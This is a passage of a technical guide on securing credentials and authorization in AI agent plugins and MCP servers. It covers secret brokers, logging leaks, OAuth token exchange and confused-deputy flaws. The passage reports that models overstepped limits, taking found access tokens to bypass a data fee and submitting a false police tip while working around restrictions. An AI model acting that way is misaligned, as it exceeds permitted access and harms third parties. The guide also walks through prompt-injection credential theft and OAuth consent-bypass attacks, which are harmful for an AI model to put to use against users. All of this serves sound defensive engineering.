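Kenney and colleagues tested a broker that their own company, Corvic AI, sells. Code in its sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub but found no key in its environment variables, its own request headers or 12 common locations for credential files. The researchers also sent requests to three websites that return whatever headers they receive, and none received the key. All 16 checks passed, but the test was small and didn't cover redirects or DNS rebinding, which an attacker might use to send the key elsewhere.

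Their second connection failed because the broker put the key in a header, while the service, a database of economic statistics, required it in the web address. The failure did not expose the key. Developers should therefore test each service with the broker before relying on it.

The table compares the four methods, assuming that the plugin reads the key from the first three and that the broker runs under a separate account, outside the plugin's container:

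| Attack | Environment variable | Operating-system key store | Secret manager | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Reading a configuration file or backup | Only if the value isn't saved in a file | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it on the plugin's machine |
| Reading a key that the plugin printed | No | No | No | Stops it |
| Stealing the key through another program under the same account | No | Sometimes | Usually not | Stops it |
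| Taking over the plugin to steal the key | No | No | No | Stops it |
| Taking over the plugin to issue refunds | No | No | No | Can only limit them |
| Using injected text to request a wrong refund | No | No | No | Can only limit it |

The shop's payment key justifies running the broker as an extra program because anyone who stole it could use it from anywhere. A local plugin with one user and a key of limited value can reasonably rely on the operating system's key store.

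Central storage also increases the damage a mistake can do. GitGuardian's researchers found a path traversal flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a token that let them run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and access the keys of thousands of customers.

Even with a broker, the payment API accepts a key that anyone could use if it leaked from the broker. Ganesan proposes replacing such keys with private keys that stay in a secure chip and sign each request, so an attacker couldn't copy them. A person would also have to approve high-risk actions. The proposal has no full implementation yet, and many services would have to accept the signatures or work through an intermediary.

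### Credentials in logs and output

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, traced most of the careless leaks they found to logging and other output. They recorded all 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022. They examined the sample in three stages:

1. An automated search looked for signs of credentials in the skills' code and written instructions. It kept code that passed a credential to a network, logging or file operation, and instructions that mentioned handling one or contained suspicious wording. This left 3,156 skills.
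2. The researchers ran these skills with Claude Code in isolated containers that contained mock credentials. Each mock credential had a unique marker, so a leak could be traced to its skill. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the content it read. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 1,427 skills.
3. Three reviewers compared each skill's behaviour with its description. They cleared 907, mostly because the skill had sent a credential to a service that it openly used.

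The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and accounted for 337 issues. One advertised weather forecasts but read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. The other 437 were careless, and their 1,371 issues fell into four groups:

| Mistake | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials in logs, debugging output or replies | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
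| Hard-coded credentials | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
| Credentials in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
| Credentials left in temporary files, shell history and similar places | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

The 3.1% figure is probably too low for this marketplace, because the search did not follow credentials from one variable to another and analysed only Python and JavaScript in detail.

A debugging print does more damage in a skill than in most server software. On an ordinary server, the printed text goes to a terminal or a log that few people can read. When an agent runs a skill's script, the framework adds the printed text to the model's context, because the agent needs the script's result. The model may then repeat a printed key in an answer or pass it to another tool, and the host may save it in the chat history. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access and refresh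 tokens, and Chen and colleagues confirmed in the sandbox that injected instructions could extract them.

Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked mainly or only when the content they read contained hostile instructions. A developer who tested such a skill with ordinary requests could easily have missed the flaw.

A key reaches the model's context if an MCP server's handler includes it in a result or in an error message that the host forwards. The server's log doesn't enter the context automatically. Over the stdio transport, standard output carries protocol messages, so debugging text belongs in standard error, which the host may save.

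Logging is also the main way MCP servers risk leaking credentials. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 10,655 servers and found a risk of leaking credentials or personal data in 1,317 of them, or 12.4%. Of these, 1,110 printed or logged something that looked like a credential, while only 43 sent sensitive data from memory to an outside service or returned it from a tool. They checked 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed the risk in 192.

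This rate can't be compared directly with the 3.1% for skills, because Yan and colleagues didn't run the servers and also counted personal data such as email addresses. They even counted an API key in a request header as a leak, although many services expect it there.

### Did AI assistants cause the leaks?

Chen and colleagues found references to AI assistants in the commit messages of about 72% of the hard-coded cases. They suggest that these assistants spread insecure patterns, but they don't report how many of the other skills had such references. People who publish skills already use AI agents, so the share could be just as high among skills with no leaked keys.

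*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, is the nearest available comparison. It found AI bot activity in 8.3% of MCP server repositories and estimated that AI was involved in at least 20%. Those shares are much lower than 72%, but the comparison is rough because the study looked at a different kind of plugin and used a different detection method.

GitGuardian found that 3.2% of public commits written with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The gap had closed by December, when Claude Code commits contained 13 secrets per 1,000, about the same as commits by people alone. For much of the year, Claude Code commits were about twice as long, which gave each one more chances to include a secret. GitGuardian's figures are slightly inconsistent, because the yearly average of 3.2% is higher than the rate in the worst month, 31 secrets per 1,000 commits. The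 figures suggest that assistants may have contributed to leaks in mid-2025, but they don't support blaming AI for 72% of the hard-coded keys in skills.

An ordinary scan for credentials in `print` and logging calls is still worthwhile, although Chen and colleagues write in their skills study that 76.3% of the affected skills (397) can be detected only by analysing code and written instructions together. Their first search flagged only 309 candidates from the instructions, so it must have flagged at least 88 of the 397 from code alone. Reviewers probably needed the instructions to judge whether a skill's behaviour was legitimate.

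The paper also calls 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable because they leaked a credential while running. When a skill only prints the credential, as many do, an attacker would still need a way to read the output, such as access to the logs or a prompt injection that sends the key elsewhere.

### Redacting output

The best repair is to avoid logging the secret in the first place. Yan and colleagues show a server that wrote all its request headers to a debug log, including the access token. The handler can log only the fields that somebody will need:

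```python
# Unsafe: the headers include the key
logger.debug("Payment request: %s", headers)

# Safe: only named fields
logger.info("refund invoice=%s amount_cents=%s status=%s",
            invoice_id, amount_cents, response.status_code)
```

The NSA's advice to log every call with its exact parameters is safe only if the parameters contain no secrets. A free-text field can contain one, for example when a customer types a password into a refund note. Developers can log the note's length instead of its text.

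A type such as Pydantic's `SecretStr` can keep a forgotten print statement from exposing a key. Printing it shows asterisks, and the program has to call `get_secret_value()` to get the real key. The returned value is unprotected, so code that puts it in a header can still leak it by printing the header.

A filter on everything that leaves the plugin can catch what these measures miss:

```python
def redact(text):
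    for secret in KNOWN_SECRETS:
        text = text.replace(secret, "[redacted]")
    return text
```

A filter that redacts credentials should cover results, error messages and logs. It must run before the text reaches the host, because the plugin can't remove anything from the model's context afterwards. Exact matching works well for long random keys, but it would garble ordinary text if a password were a common word. It also misses a key in another encoding, such as Base64.

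Pattern matching can find keys that the plugin doesn't know, because many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, but it misses unfamiliar formats and sometimes removes harmless text. Chen and colleagues want agent frameworks to filter recognised credential patterns before output enters the model's context, which would also protect users of carelessly written skills. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses and signed links from logs, while keeping the identifiers that investigators need to trace a request.

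If the payment API might return the key in a reply, the broker has to filter it out, because a plugin behind the broker doesn't have the key and so can't search for it.

### Rotation

Rotation means replacing a key before anyone knows of a leak, which limits how long a leaked key works. Developers often put it off because they don't know what will break. In GitGuardian's customer data, 60.4% of the problems flagged were keys that should already have been replaced. The company also examined secrets that malware had collected from 6,943 computers and build servers, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. A developer who misses one of those copies when replacing a key breaks whatever relies on it.

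With one central copy, the shop can replace the payment key without an interruption:

1. Create a second key with the same rights.
2. Give the new key to the broker, or to the secret manager and the plugin.
3. Make a test refund and check the payment provider's records until nothing uses the old key.
4. Disable the old key.

A plugin that reads its key only at startup needs a restart during the second step. The shop should practise the whole procedure before an emergency.

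Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived access tokens. For clients that can't store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, it also requires replacing the refresh token (the longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens) after each use. It warns that attackers can use tokens that a server has cached or logged, so even short-lived tokens need secure storage.

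### Revocation

Revoking a key means disabling it at the service that issued it. Many developers only delete a leaked key from their code, which leaves it exposed because Git keeps the old version in the project's history and other people may have copied the key.

Chen and colleagues found that keys removed from the original repositories survived in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies that don't change when a key is deleted from the original. The paper is inconsistent about how many developers acted. It reports removals from 107 repositories, which is every skill with a hard-coded key, but elsewhere says that developers fixed only 91.6% of the cases, which would be 98 skills. Either way, anyone who has a copy of a deleted key can still use it until its owner revokes it.

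Many owners don't revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Some operators of exposed Docker registries closed public access within weeks, but several of the keys in those registries remained valid.

If the payment key appears in a public repository, the shop should revoke it immediately, even if refunds stop until a new key is in place. It should then check the payment provider's records for refunds it doesn't recognise, going back to the day the key was first exposed. Cleaning the repository can wait until after that. A key that has entered a model's context also needs replacing, because deleting the chat may leave copies in the host's logs, the agent's memory or the model provider's records.

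## Passing a user's authority to another service

The payment key belongs to the shop, and the payment API accepts it for any refund. When customer 17 asks for €80 back on invoice 1042, the plugin's request to the API doesn't identify the customer. If the handler failed to check who owns the invoice, the API would pay anyway. The plugin would then be a confused deputy, a program led to use its rights for a caller who lacks them.

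The plugin could instead forward the access token that arrived with the customer's request, or obtain a new token that covers only refunds for this customer. The table compares these options with the shared key, which acts as a service account (an account that belongs to a program). The comparison applies only if the payment API accepts tokens from the shop's own login system, and outside providers often don't accept them.

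| | Service account | Customer's token forwarded | New narrow token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rights apply at the payment API | The plugin's | The customer's, for everything the token covers | The customer's, for refunds only |
| The handler skips the ownership check | Customer 17 can refund anyone's invoice | The API can refuse | The API can refuse |
| An attacker steals the credential | Refunds on any invoice until the shop revokes the key | Everything the token permits, at every service that accepts it | Refunds for one customer, for a few minutes |
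| What the API's log shows | The plugin, for every refund | The customer, with no sign of the plugin | The customer and the plugin |

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that unmodified OAuth pushes agents towards replaying the user's token or using broad static keys, and that both practices make it hard to establish who did what.

Even with the narrow token, an attacker who controls the plugin process can request a new token for every customer who calls the plugin during the attack. Customers who don't use the assistant in that period are safe, whereas the service account would expose them too. None of the options stops injected text from triggering a refund that the user is entitled to make, and a support employee may be entitled to refund thousands of invoices.

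### The roles in OAuth

In OAuth, the resource owner is the user whose data or money is at stake. The client is the program that requests access. The authorization server logs the user in, gets their consent and issues tokens, and the resource server accepts those tokens.

When the assistant calls the invoice plugin, the host application is the client and the plugin is the resource server. When the plugin then calls the payment API, it becomes the client. Zhou and colleagues found this double role in 81 of the 119 remote servers whose OAuth logins they could test from start to finish.

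Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a login works like this:

1. The host calls the plugin without a token. The plugin answers with HTTP 401 and the address of a document that names its authorization server.
2. The host opens that server's login page in the user's browser, and the user approves the requested rights.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with an authorization code, a short-lived value that works once.
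4. The host trades the code for an access token and sends the token with every later request.

The model takes no part in the login, so the token can stay out of its context.

### Checking an incoming token

Many authorization servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed JSON documents. Customer 17's token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
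  "sub": "customer-17",
  "aud": "https://invoices.shop.example/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices:read refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server, and the subject (`sub`) is the user. The audience (`aud`) is the service for which the server issued the token, here the invoice plugin. The scope lists the permitted actions, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. With the Python library PyJWT, the plugin can check the token like this:

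```python
claims = jwt.decode(
    token, signing_key, algorithms=["RS256"],
    issuer="https://login.shop.example",
    audience="https://invoices.shop.example/mcp",
    options={"require": ["iss", "sub", "aud", "exp"]},
)
if "refunds:create" not in claims.get("scope", "").split():
    raise InsufficientScope("refunds:create")
user = load_user(claims["iss"], claims["sub"])
```

The code checks the signature first because anyone can write a token with the right fields. The verification key must come from the authorization server's published keys, never from the token. Without the `require` option, PyJWT accepts a token with no expiry time. The code splits the scope into words because a substring search would also accept a longer scope that contained `refunds:create`.

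The last line produces the `user` value that the refund handler used earlier to look up the invoice. It combines the issuer with the subject because two authorization servers could both use the subject "customer-17".

If the plugin forwarded this token, the payment API would make the same checks with a different result:

| Check | Invoice plugin | Payment API |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and issuer | Passes | Passes |
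| Expiry | Passes | Passes |
| Audience | Passes | Fails: the token is for the invoice plugin |
| Scope | Passes | Not reached |

Some authorization servers issue random strings instead of JWTs. The plugin then has to query the server to find out what the token permits, and apply the same checks to the response.

If a valid token lacks a scope that the call needs, the plugin should answer with HTTP 403 and name every scope the operation requires, so that the host can ask the user for more rights in one step. The shop can therefore start each customer with `invoices:read` and request `refunds:create` only at the first refund. If a customer has only looked at invoices, a thief who steals their token can't use it for refunds.

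The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends this gradual approach and warns against catch-all scopes such as `full-access`, partly because users refuse consent when the requested access is too broad. It also lists relying on the scope alone as a common mistake. The `refunds:create` scope lets customer 17 request refunds in general, so the handler still has to check who owns invoice 1042.

### Exchanging the token for a narrower one

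The plugin now needs a token that the payment API will accept. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard RFC 8693, define a request for this purpose. The plugin sends the customer's token back to the authorization server, proves its own identity and names the service and the right it needs:

```python
ACCESS_TOKEN = "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"

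response = httpx.post(
    "https://login.shop.example/token",
    auth=(client_id, client_secret),
    data={
        "grant_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange",
        "subject_token": customer_token,
        "subject_token_type": ACCESS_TOKEN,
        "actor_token": plugin_token,
        "actor_token_type": ACCESS_TOKEN,
        "resource": "https://payments.shop.example",
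        "scope": "refunds:create",
    },
    timeout=10,
)
```

If the shop's policy allows it, the authorization server returns a new token with these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-plugin" },
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "iat": 1796466000,
  "exp": 1796466300
}
```

The token works only at the payment API, only for refunds and only for 300 seconds. It names customer 17 as the subject and, in the `act` field, the plugin as the party acting for that customer. The API can log both.

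The `act` field depends on the actor token, which the plugin has obtained for itself. If the plugin sends only the customer's token, the payment API can't distinguish the plugin from the customer, which the standard calls impersonation. Even if the plugin sends an actor token, the authorization server decides whether to include the field, so developers should inspect an issued token before relying on the field in an audit.

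Several details of the standard affect security:

- The authorization server should require the plugin to authenticate. Otherwise, anyone who steals a customer's token can exchange it too.
- Every requested scope applies at every requested service. A plugin that asked for refund and file-writing rights at both the payment API and the file store would get both rights at both services, so it should request one token per service.
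- Revoking the customer's original token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, which is a good reason for a short life. The standard's own example lasts one minute.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that the narrowing depends on the scope the client requests, and that a server may grant more than an intermediary held. The paper proposes a design in which each party can pass on only a subset of its own rights. With ordinary token exchange, the shop has to configure such a limit itself. Its authorization server should let the invoice plugin request only `refunds:create` at the payment API, and only with a customer token that already has the refund scope.

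Products may also record the acting party differently. McGuinness (2026) notes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to record it across token types.

A plugin may keep the new token for a few minutes to save a request, but it must store it under the issuer and user, never in one shared variable. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others that found that MCP servers commonly reused cached authorization regardless of who was calling. A server with this flaw could process customer 18's refund with customer 17's token.

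For large refunds, the shop could require fresh approval before it issues the token. *AI Identity* describes a flow in which the agent sends its request to the identity provider, which asks the user to approve it on a registered device. This can stop a refund requested through prompt injection that every token check would allow, provided the user reads the approval request.

### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

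Token passthrough means forwarding a caller's access token to another service. It works only if the payment API ignores the token's audience (the service it was issued for), or if the host gives the plugin a token meant for the payment API. In the first case, any service that receives a customer's token can use it at the other services. In the second, the plugin accepts a token that wasn't issued for it and may not be able to read the token's fields.

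Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a plugin (which MCP calls a server) may accept tokens issued for it but must not "accept or transit any other tokens". The MCP guidance gives several reasons. A host that holds a token for the downstream service can bypass the plugin's rate limits and request checks. The plugin can't reliably tell its callers apart, and the service's log may attribute a request to the wrong program. Someone with a stolen token can also use the plugin as a relay to extract data.

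Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes a production server whose MCP access token contained the user's name and an access key for the service behind the server. An attacker who obtained the token could skip the plugin and call that service directly.

Passthrough seems uncommon. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned 14,353 MCP servers and estimated that about 0.54% forwarded tokens, after correcting for the scanner's errors. But many servers use static keys and never receive a user's token, so the share among servers that use OAuth must be higher.

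### The rules since July 2026

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 gives duties to both sides of a login:

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Name the MCP server in the `resource` parameter | Host | Getting a token that works at other services |
| Reject any token issued for another service | Plugin | Accepting a token stolen or forwarded from elsewhere |
| Use PKCE | Host | Theft of an authorization code |
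| Compare the issuer in the login response with the expected one | Host | Sending a code to the wrong authorization server |
| Obtain a separate token for each downstream service | Plugin | Token passthrough |

The `resource` parameter is a resource indicator, the address of the service where the client intends to use the token. The host must send it in both the login request and the token request, even if the authorization server doesn't support it.

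A server that mishandles the `resource` parameter undermines the audience check. According to GitLab's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026), FastMCP's login component issued tokens for its own configured base address instead of the server named in the request, so a token requested for one server could work at another. The consent page named the intended server, but according to GCVE's *GHSA-5h2m-4q8j-pqpj* (2026), that isn't a proper safeguard because users can overlook it. The recommended fix is to issue each token for the server named in `resource`.

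Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) protects the authorization code as it passes through the browser. The host generates a random secret and sends only its hash with the login request. The host must then present the secret itself to exchange the code for a token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. The host must use the SHA-256 method (S256) whenever it can, and must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise PKCE support.

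The authorization server also has to enforce PKCE. On 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, an attacker could start a login without PKCE or with a weaker version that sends the secret unhashed. Only these 119 allowed self-registration and a complete test, so the share may differ among the other OAuth servers.

The issuer check is new in this revision. It prevents a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks the host into sending it an authorization code issued by an honest server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers consider this attack more prevalent in MCP because one client typically connects to many servers. The host must record the expected issuer before opening the browser. When the response arrives, the host compares its `iss` value with the recorded issuer, character for character, before sending the code anywhere.

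McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, writes that checking `iss` "closes an entire class of mix-up attacks", but the protection is only partial for now because authorization servers aren't yet required to send the parameter. If a server omits `iss` and never advertised support for it, the host may proceed. The maintainers expect to make `iss` mandatory in a later revision.

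Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the revision's authorization changes are based on long-established OAuth practice. A company that already runs an authorization server can therefore use much of its existing setup for plugins. With the Enterprise Managed Authorization extension, companies can also use their own identity provider to manage which MCP servers employees can access. The extension controls who can reach the invoice plugin, but the plugin still needs its own way to call the payment API.

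### Plugins without OAuth

Authorization is optional in MCP. Plugins that use HTTP should follow these rules if they support authorization. Local plugins that use stdio should instead take their credentials from the environment, so they have no token from the host to check.

Using one credential for every request is reasonable on a laptop with one user, because the credential normally belongs to the person making the request. It becomes dangerous if somebody later moves the plugin to a server for a whole team, because every caller then acts with the rights of whoever supplied the credential.

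### The confused deputy in OAuth proxies

The shop controls its own authorization server, but many MCP servers connect to somebody else's service, such as GitHub. Developers normally have to register each client with an authorization server in advance, and there are too many MCP hosts to do this by hand. Dynamic client registration lets hosts register themselves, but only 27 of the 660 authorization servers that Obsidian Security tested supported it.

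Many MCP servers therefore act as OAuth proxies. The proxy registers the hosts itself and issues tokens to them. To the service behind it, the proxy is a single client with one client ID for everybody. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists four conditions that together make this arrangement vulnerable:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the service.
- Hosts can register themselves with the proxy.
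- The service remembers a user's consent to that client ID in a browser cookie.
- The proxy doesn't get the user's consent for each host before sending the user to the service.

Suppose a user has approved the proxy once, through an honest host. An attacker then registers a client whose return address is the attacker's server, and persuades the user to open a login link. The service recognises the client ID and the cookie, so it skips its consent page. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's return address, and the attacker can exchange it for a token that acts as the user. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the login and has the secret.

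The proxy can fix this by recording each user's consent separately for each client. Before it contacts the service, it checks whether this user has approved this client. If not, it shows its own page with the client's name, the requested rights and the return address. The return address matters because an attacker can register a client under a familiar name. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the return address.

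Consent must also be tied to the browser in which the user gave it. Otherwise, an attacker can approve the page in their own browser and pass the rest of the login to the victim. To prevent this, the proxy can set a random cookie after the user approves and check it when the service sends the browser back:

```python
login = pending_logins.pop(request.query_params.get("state"), None)
browser_id = request.cookies.get("__Host-login")
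if login is None or login.expired or login.browser_id != browser_id:
    raise HTTPException(403)
```

The `state` value is a random identifier that the proxy created for this login, and `pop` makes it work only once. The `__Host-` prefix in the cookie's name keeps other subdomains from setting the cookie. Without the prefix, an attacker who controlled a neglected subdomain could plant their own cookie in the victim's browser.

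FastMCP needed more than one fix for this problem. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) lists version 2.13.0 as the fix for an early form, which arose because Microsoft's Entra ID doesn't support dynamic registration. Later versions asked for consent, but GCVE's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026) explains that the code handling the return from GitHub didn't check whether the consent came from the same browser. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 8.2 and lists version 3.2.0 as the fix.

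Square's MCP server had the same gap. Its tools could process transactions and read merchants' bank details. Obsidian Security found that if a user had already authorized the server, one click on a malicious link could give an attacker access to that user's account. Square's first fix restricted the return addresses of newly registered clients, but clients registered earlier kept working. A fix to registration should therefore also cover existing clients.

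Some proxies store the host's return address in the `state` value, which passes through the user's browser. Zhou and colleagues found 40 servers that kept routing information there, and 7 of the 119 accepted an altered return address. The code above avoids this problem by keeping the address on the server, in `pending_logins`.

Proxies can also limit which return addresses they accept at registration. In the same test, 114 of the 119 servers accepted any address from an anonymous caller.

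MCP has deprecated dynamic registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. Under this method, the client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes a document with the client's name and return addresses. The authorization server has to fetch that document, so it needs the same SSRF protection as `import_attachment`. Many proxies would be unnecessary if services supported these documents themselves, but Obsidian Security found that only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported them.

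### Earlier flaws in ChatGPT plugins

Similar mistakes appeared in the first generation of plugins. In March 2024, Salt Security (2024) reported three kinds of flaw involving ChatGPT plugins that its research team, Salt Labs, had found.

One flaw was in how ChatGPT installed plugins. To install one, a user approved a code from the plugin's website, and ChatGPT used that code to connect the account. An attacker could get a victim to approve the attacker's code instead. This installed a plugin with the attacker's credentials on the victim's account, and the plugin could receive messages that the victim wrote to ChatGPT. The attacker did this without stealing the victim's own authority, because the victim was unknowingly working through the attacker's account.

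Another flaw was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, which didn't properly authenticate users during installation. An attacker could supply someone else's user ID and receive a code that represented that person. With the AskTheCode plugin, the code could give the attacker access to the victim's GitHub repositories. SC Media called this a zero-click exploit, meaning the victim didn't have to do anything. The fix is to take the user's identity from a verified login, as the refund handler does with `user`.

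Several other plugins didn't validate the address a login returned to, so a crafted link could send the user's authorization code to an attacker. The vendors fixed all three kinds of flaw, and Salt Labs found no evidence that attackers had used them. However, Zhou and colleagues still found weak return-address checks in 28 of the 119 MCP servers they tested in 2026.

### When the service offers no narrow token

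Many services support neither token exchange nor narrow scopes. A developer's issue report, rmcp-openapi-server's *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, explains the difficulty. The software turns existing web APIs into MCP tools and forwards the caller's token to them. The report acknowledges that this breaks MCP's rules but argues that every alternative has a substantial cost:

| Approach | Advantage | Cost |
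|---|---|---|
| Token passthrough | The API applies the user's own rights | Violates MCP, and one token works in two places |
| One service account | Simple, and works with almost any API | The API can't distinguish users, so the plugin must check every permission |
| Stored credentials for each user | The API can identify the user | The plugin becomes a valuable target |
| A second OAuth login | A separate token for each user | An extra consent step, stored tokens and the risks of an OAuth proxy |
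| Token exchange | A short-lived token for one service | The API must accept such tokens, and few do |

The report is right that passthrough preserves the user's identity better than a service account does. The API's existing permission checks also keep working if the plugin only translates requests and has no rights of its own. But the proposed passthrough setting leaves audience validation off by default and only logs a warning. If an operator ignores the warning, the plugin will accept tokens meant for other services.

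OAuth proxies already handle interactive logins to a second service when the user connects, although the report also says that MCP doesn't support such logins. For a service that supports ordinary OAuth, a second login with careful consent checks is usually the best option. If one company runs both the plugin and the API, it can instead build the MCP server into the API, which removes the second connection.

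If a service offers only full-access scopes, a separate token for each user still prevents one customer from acting as another, but anyone who steals a customer's token can do everything that customer can. A broker like the one for the payment key can reduce that risk.

The shop's real payment provider probably has no accounts for the shop's customers, so it can't accept a token that names customer 17. The shop can still use token exchange on the part of the path it controls. The plugin obtains the five-minute token for the payment broker and sends it with the refund request. The broker checks the token, confirms that invoice 1042 belongs to customer 17, and then calls the provider with the shop's key.

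The provider's log still shows only the shop, so the broker should record the customer, the plugin and the provider's refund number together. An attacker who took over the plugin could now refund only the invoices of customers whose tokens reached the plugin, instead of any invoice. However, the broker now needs access to the invoice records and must make its own permission checks.

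## Protecting the services that plugins call

In the refund design above, the plugin's handler checks who owns invoice 1042, and the payment broker then checks again. The second check is needed because the broker cannot confirm that the handler is correct or that the request reflects what the customer really wants. The broker should therefore treat the plugin like any other untrusted caller and apply the shop's rules to every request itself.

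### Requests that bypass the plugin

The handler's checks apply only to requests that go through it. Anyone with a valid credential and a network path to the broker can send requests directly to the broker. The caller might be an attacker who has taken over the plugin process, another team's plugin that lacks an ownership check, or a monthly accounting script.

Models sometimes find such routes themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour found in the company's own tests and internal work, including getting around a token or a fee that restricted access to data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises the individual cases. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found valid access tokens in the configuration of a local government's property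 map and used them to query the map's server directly. Any restriction enforced only in the map's interface had no effect on those requests. In another, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the usual fee.

### What a manipulated model can reach

A correct plugin doesn't protect the service it calls if an attacker controls the model through prompt injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that developers should stop expecting a complete fix for prompt injection. Bound parameters can solve SQL injection, but a language model has no comparable boundary between instructions and data.

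David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix the bug in an ordinary confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only reduce the chance of confusion and the damage it causes. If the model's output can trigger tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He advises limiting the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model.

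In the worst case for the invoice plugin, an attacker who controls customer 17's assistant can read that customer's invoices and refund up to €80. If the broker returns money only to the card that paid the invoice, the attacker gains nothing from the refund. An attacker who controls a support employee's assistant could read thousands of customers' invoices and refund them all. The employee's assistant therefore needs much stricter limits, even though it uses the same tools and code.

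### Misuse without an attacker

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model claimed to remember seeing a person in the area who fitted the description, although the page contained no description. Nobody had attacked or misled the model. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid sending forms in general.

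An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, but the website's spam filter caught it, so it never reached investigators. The police said their own safeguards had limited the impact, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

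Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, and they came from a company testing its models, not from a shop's customers. They are still relevant to plugin developers because Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence". When Claude can't complete a task, it sometimes "works around a restriction instead of stopping". If a handler refuses a request, such a model may try another tool that reaches the same service, and the service is the only place where one check covers all the tools.

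### Checks on every call

The broker should authenticate every request, including those from inside the shop's network, since an attacker could exploit an SSRF flaw in any other internal program to send one from there. The token checks in the previous section identify the calling customer and plugin. The broker then has to decide whether they may do what they ask.

Six of the ten risks in the 2023 edition of OWASP's API Security Top 10 describe what can go wrong between the plugin and the broker:

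| Risk in the OWASP list | Example at the refund service | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Broken object-level authorization | Customer 17 gives the number of customer 18's invoice | Look up the invoice together with its owner |
| 2. Broken authentication | The service accepts any request from the internal network | Check a token on every call |
| 3. Broken object property-level authorization | A request changes `total_cents`, or a reply includes internal remarks | List the fields each caller may read or change |
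| 4. Unrestricted resource consumption | A model repeats an expensive search in a loop | Limit calls, result sizes and running time |
| 5. Broken function-level authorization | A customer calls an operation meant for accountants | Check the caller's role for each operation |
| 6. Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows | Hundreds of small refunds, each of them allowed | Limit total spending and require approval |

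The other four are SSRF, misconfiguration, forgotten or outdated API versions, and trusting other APIs' data too readily.

Object-level authorization means checking that the user may act on the specific record requested. Developers easily overlook this check because the faulty request looks normal. For example, a customer with a valid login might request a refund, which customers are allowed to do, but give someone else's invoice number. Function-level checks are often missing too. The NSA observes that many MCP implementations with a login still don't distinguish between the right to read a record and the right to create, change or delete one.

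Support staff need an object-level rule as well. The shop could let employees open only the invoices of customers whose support cases they are handling. This is more complex than letting staff open any invoice, but it would limit an attacker who manipulated an employee's assistant to the invoices of perhaps a dozen customers instead of all of them.

### Row-level rules in the database

Each query in the broker and the plugin needs the condition on `customer_id`, and sooner or later a developer will forget it. The database can add the condition itself. In PostgreSQL, this feature is called row-level security:

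```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE invoices FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

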